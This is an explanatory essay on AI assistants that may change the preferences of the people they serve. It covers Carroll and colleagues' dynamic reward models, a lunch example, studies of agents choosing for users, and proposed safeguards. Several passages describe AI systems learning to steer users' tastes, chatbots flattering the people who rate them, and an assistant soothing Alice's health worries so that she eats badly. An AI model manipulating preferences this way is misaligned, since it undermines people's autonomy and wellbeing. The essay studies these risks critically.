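Regret can still be meaningful when a person's enjoyment changes. If someone tires of any café they visit too often, a designer can compare whole sequences of lunches instead of single cafés, and the person may agree throughout about which sequence is best. Regret becomes a problem when the person would disagree about this before and after their preferences change. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no plan is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. They model such problems as dynamic reward Markov decision processes, in which the assistant's actions can change the person's reward function as well as the world.

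Suppose an app orders 50 lunches for someone who currently gets 6 points of enjoyment from each lunch from an independent café and 2 from each lunch from a burger chain. Five burgers in a row would permanently change their taste, giving them 8 points from the chain and 3 from the café. The new taste would be easy to satisfy because the chain is always open and every burger is the same. The app can order from the café as the person asks, or it can change their taste by ordering only burgers.

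| Taste used to judge all 50 lunches | Total if the app follows requests | Total if the app steers |
|---|---|---|
| The person's taste at the start | 300 | 100 |
| Their taste on the day of each lunch | 300 | 370 |
| Their taste at the end | 300 | 400 |

Following requests has no regret when judged by the person's original taste, but a regret of 250 when judged by the burger lover's taste. Steering has a regret of 200 by the original taste and none by the burger lover's. An app trained to maximize the person's final satisfaction would learn to steer, even if nobody designed it to manipulate people.

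If each lunch is scored by the person's taste that day, steering loses 4 points on each of the first five lunches and gains 2 on every later one, so it raises the total score if there are more than 15 lunches. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this. When a preference change is irreversible and leads to a higher average reward than the person could have had without it, a system that maximizes reward this way will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead.

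Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent steering. Clickbait gets a click today and loses the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. An app that scores every lunch by the user's final taste would steer that taste even with five lunches, because it would count all five burgers at 8 points.

The arithmetic also can't show whether steering is wrong. If the burgers were vegetable dishes that the person learned to love, the same numbers would fit a successful change of diet. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples, where changing the story can make the same influence look desirable. Adding up the scores also assumes that 8 points from the burger lover mean more enjoyment than 6 from the same person before the change, and no measurement in the model supports that.

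Existing training methods resemble some rows of the table. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement are closest to the middle row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to the last row, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. The match is loose, but it would help explain why chatbots flatter the people who rate them.

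### What AI agents choose for people

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, studied what happens when language models choose on people's behalf. In their first study, GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages that a user already followed. Across 1,000 users, the pages it picked were more popular on average than random picks from the same pairs, and were spread less evenly across topics. Giving the model a profile of the user made its picks less generic but narrowed the topics further.

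In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a list of 150. GPT-5-mini then made the same number of choices for each person, either with no information about them or with a summary based on their past ChatGPT conversations. The table shows the standardized differences between its choices and people's own, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Agent | How unusual the choices were | Spread across categories | How different the items were from each other |
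|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | much less (−2.20) | more (+0.29) | more (+0.29) |
| Personalized | more (+0.74) | about the same | less (−0.18) |

Neither agent in this study made choices both less distinctive and less diverse, although the paper's title says that agents do both. The generic agent chose popular items of many kinds, while the personalized agent chose less popular items that resembled each other. Personalization may be worse for someone still learning what they want, because the agent builds a profile from past choices that were partly guesses and then selects more of the same. Matz and colleagues found that personalized agents narrowed choices more when they relied on the person's past choices in the same category, and when they picked items one at a time.

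These studies measured what the agents picked but not what people came to want, since nobody had to watch the films and then choose again. One result suggests that mild steering has little effect. When ChatGPT decided the order in which people saw the items, their own choices were almost as unusual and varied as when the order was random. Both models are now old, and newer ones may choose differently.

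There is better evidence that technology can change people's attitudes, though it doesn't involve assistants. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized experiment before the 2018 US elections in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarized. No comparable experiment seems to have tested whether months of help from an AI assistant change someone's tastes.

### Judging by the earlier person

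The obvious safeguard against steering is to judge everything by what the person wanted before the assistant got involved. In the lunch example, this rules out the burgers. It also seems to remove any reason for the assistant to change people's preferences, since the change wouldn't affect its score.

But the rule can trap people in their first opinions. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns. Updating the preferences now and then may not help, because someone who still thinks the same way will probably confirm them. The rule also doesn't always prevent change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves this ambition makes him a poet and keeps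 him one, even though by then he wants to stop.

One possible fix is to judge the help by the preferences the person would have developed without the assistant. This allows for growing up and changing one's mind, but it doesn't count it as a benefit when the assistant helps someone develop better preferences than they would have otherwise. Someone who disliked the idea of celeriac and would never have tried it alone would still count as disliking it, even if the assistant persuaded them to try it and they liked it.

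### Judging by the later person

People usually know more after an experience than before it, which is a good reason to trust their later judgment. But steering corrupts that judgment. For example, the burger lover is pleased with all 50 lunches and wouldn't change any of them.

Kanwal and Tran therefore make later approval only one of several limits on what an assistant may do. Another is that the assistant shouldn't put a person's short-term wants in lasting conflict with their deeper commitments. If the burger lover still cares about eating well, the assistant's help would violate this limit.

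It wouldn't catch a more thorough change. In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of Alice's story, the assistant learns in training that soothing her worries about health leads to more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly with no inner conflict, and she approves of how she came to eat that way. Only a separate limit on how far the assistant may shift her preferences could rule this out. Kanwal and Tran want such limits too, but somebody has to set them, and a limit strict enough to protect Alice might also stop an assistant from teaching someone to enjoy vegetables.

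### Asking for informed endorsement

An assistant could ask which preferences people regard as their own, instead of favoring the earlier or later person. Kahneman defended this idea in emails to Sugden in 2015. He thought people often feel that some of their choices, such as those they make calmly and with time to think, reflect their "true self" better than others.

Kahneman's example was someone who arrives at a theater having lost either their ticket or the same amount of cash, and must decide whether to buy a ticket. People who considered the lost ticket first often said no, then changed to yes when they considered the lost cash. People who started with the cash said yes both times. He inferred that they trusted the broader view, in which a lost ticket is just lost money. He described this as an informal observation.

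Sugden objected that the method works only if people have stable opinions about which situations bring out their true selves. He doubted that people are so consistent about this, which is another hidden preference. Kahneman replied that the preferences needn't be complete or fully rational. When people notice that they have judged the same medical program differently depending on whether they heard about lives saved or lives lost, they often can't say which judgment is theirs. Kahneman accepted that the method gives no answer in such cases.

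An assistant could apply this to Alice by asking her before and after dinner which of her two instructions to follow. If she gives the same answer both times, the assistant has a reasonable basis for acting on it. If her answer depends on how hungry she is, the assistant has learned only that she is divided.

Paul's argument raises a further difficulty for learners, who can't be fully informed about an experience they haven't had. But they can still judge the process that may change their preferences. The app could tell its user that a week of burgers may change their taste, and ask whether they want that. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, considers influence potentially acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and allows informed refusal. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that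 tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

### Leaving room to experiment

The most cautious proposal in Carroll and colleagues' paper allows an assistant to influence someone only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as if the assistant had done nothing. Steering someone towards burgers fails this test because the original person would rate the result at 100 points instead of 300. But most useful help may fail too. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that if no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

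A less strict approach is to let people try things while making it easy to go back. The app could order five burgers with the user's consent, then five lunches from the independent café, and then let them choose. If they still want burgers, they have at least compared the two recently. If the craving has faded, it was probably just habit. This approach loses 20 points by the original taste, but it gives the person a say, which the options in the first and last rows of the table do not.

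Trials aren't neutral, since their order and number can affect what the person ends up liking. They also can't undo a permanent change. In the lunch example, the person would still prefer burgers after any number of better lunches. An assistant should therefore be freer with trials that people can easily reverse than with those they can't. For people with no fixed preference, An and colleagues suggest that an assistant might ask only when the consequences are substantial. By that standard, an assistant could add an unfamiliar café to the week's lunches with little more than general permission, but it should ask before encouraging someone to give up a career for poetry.
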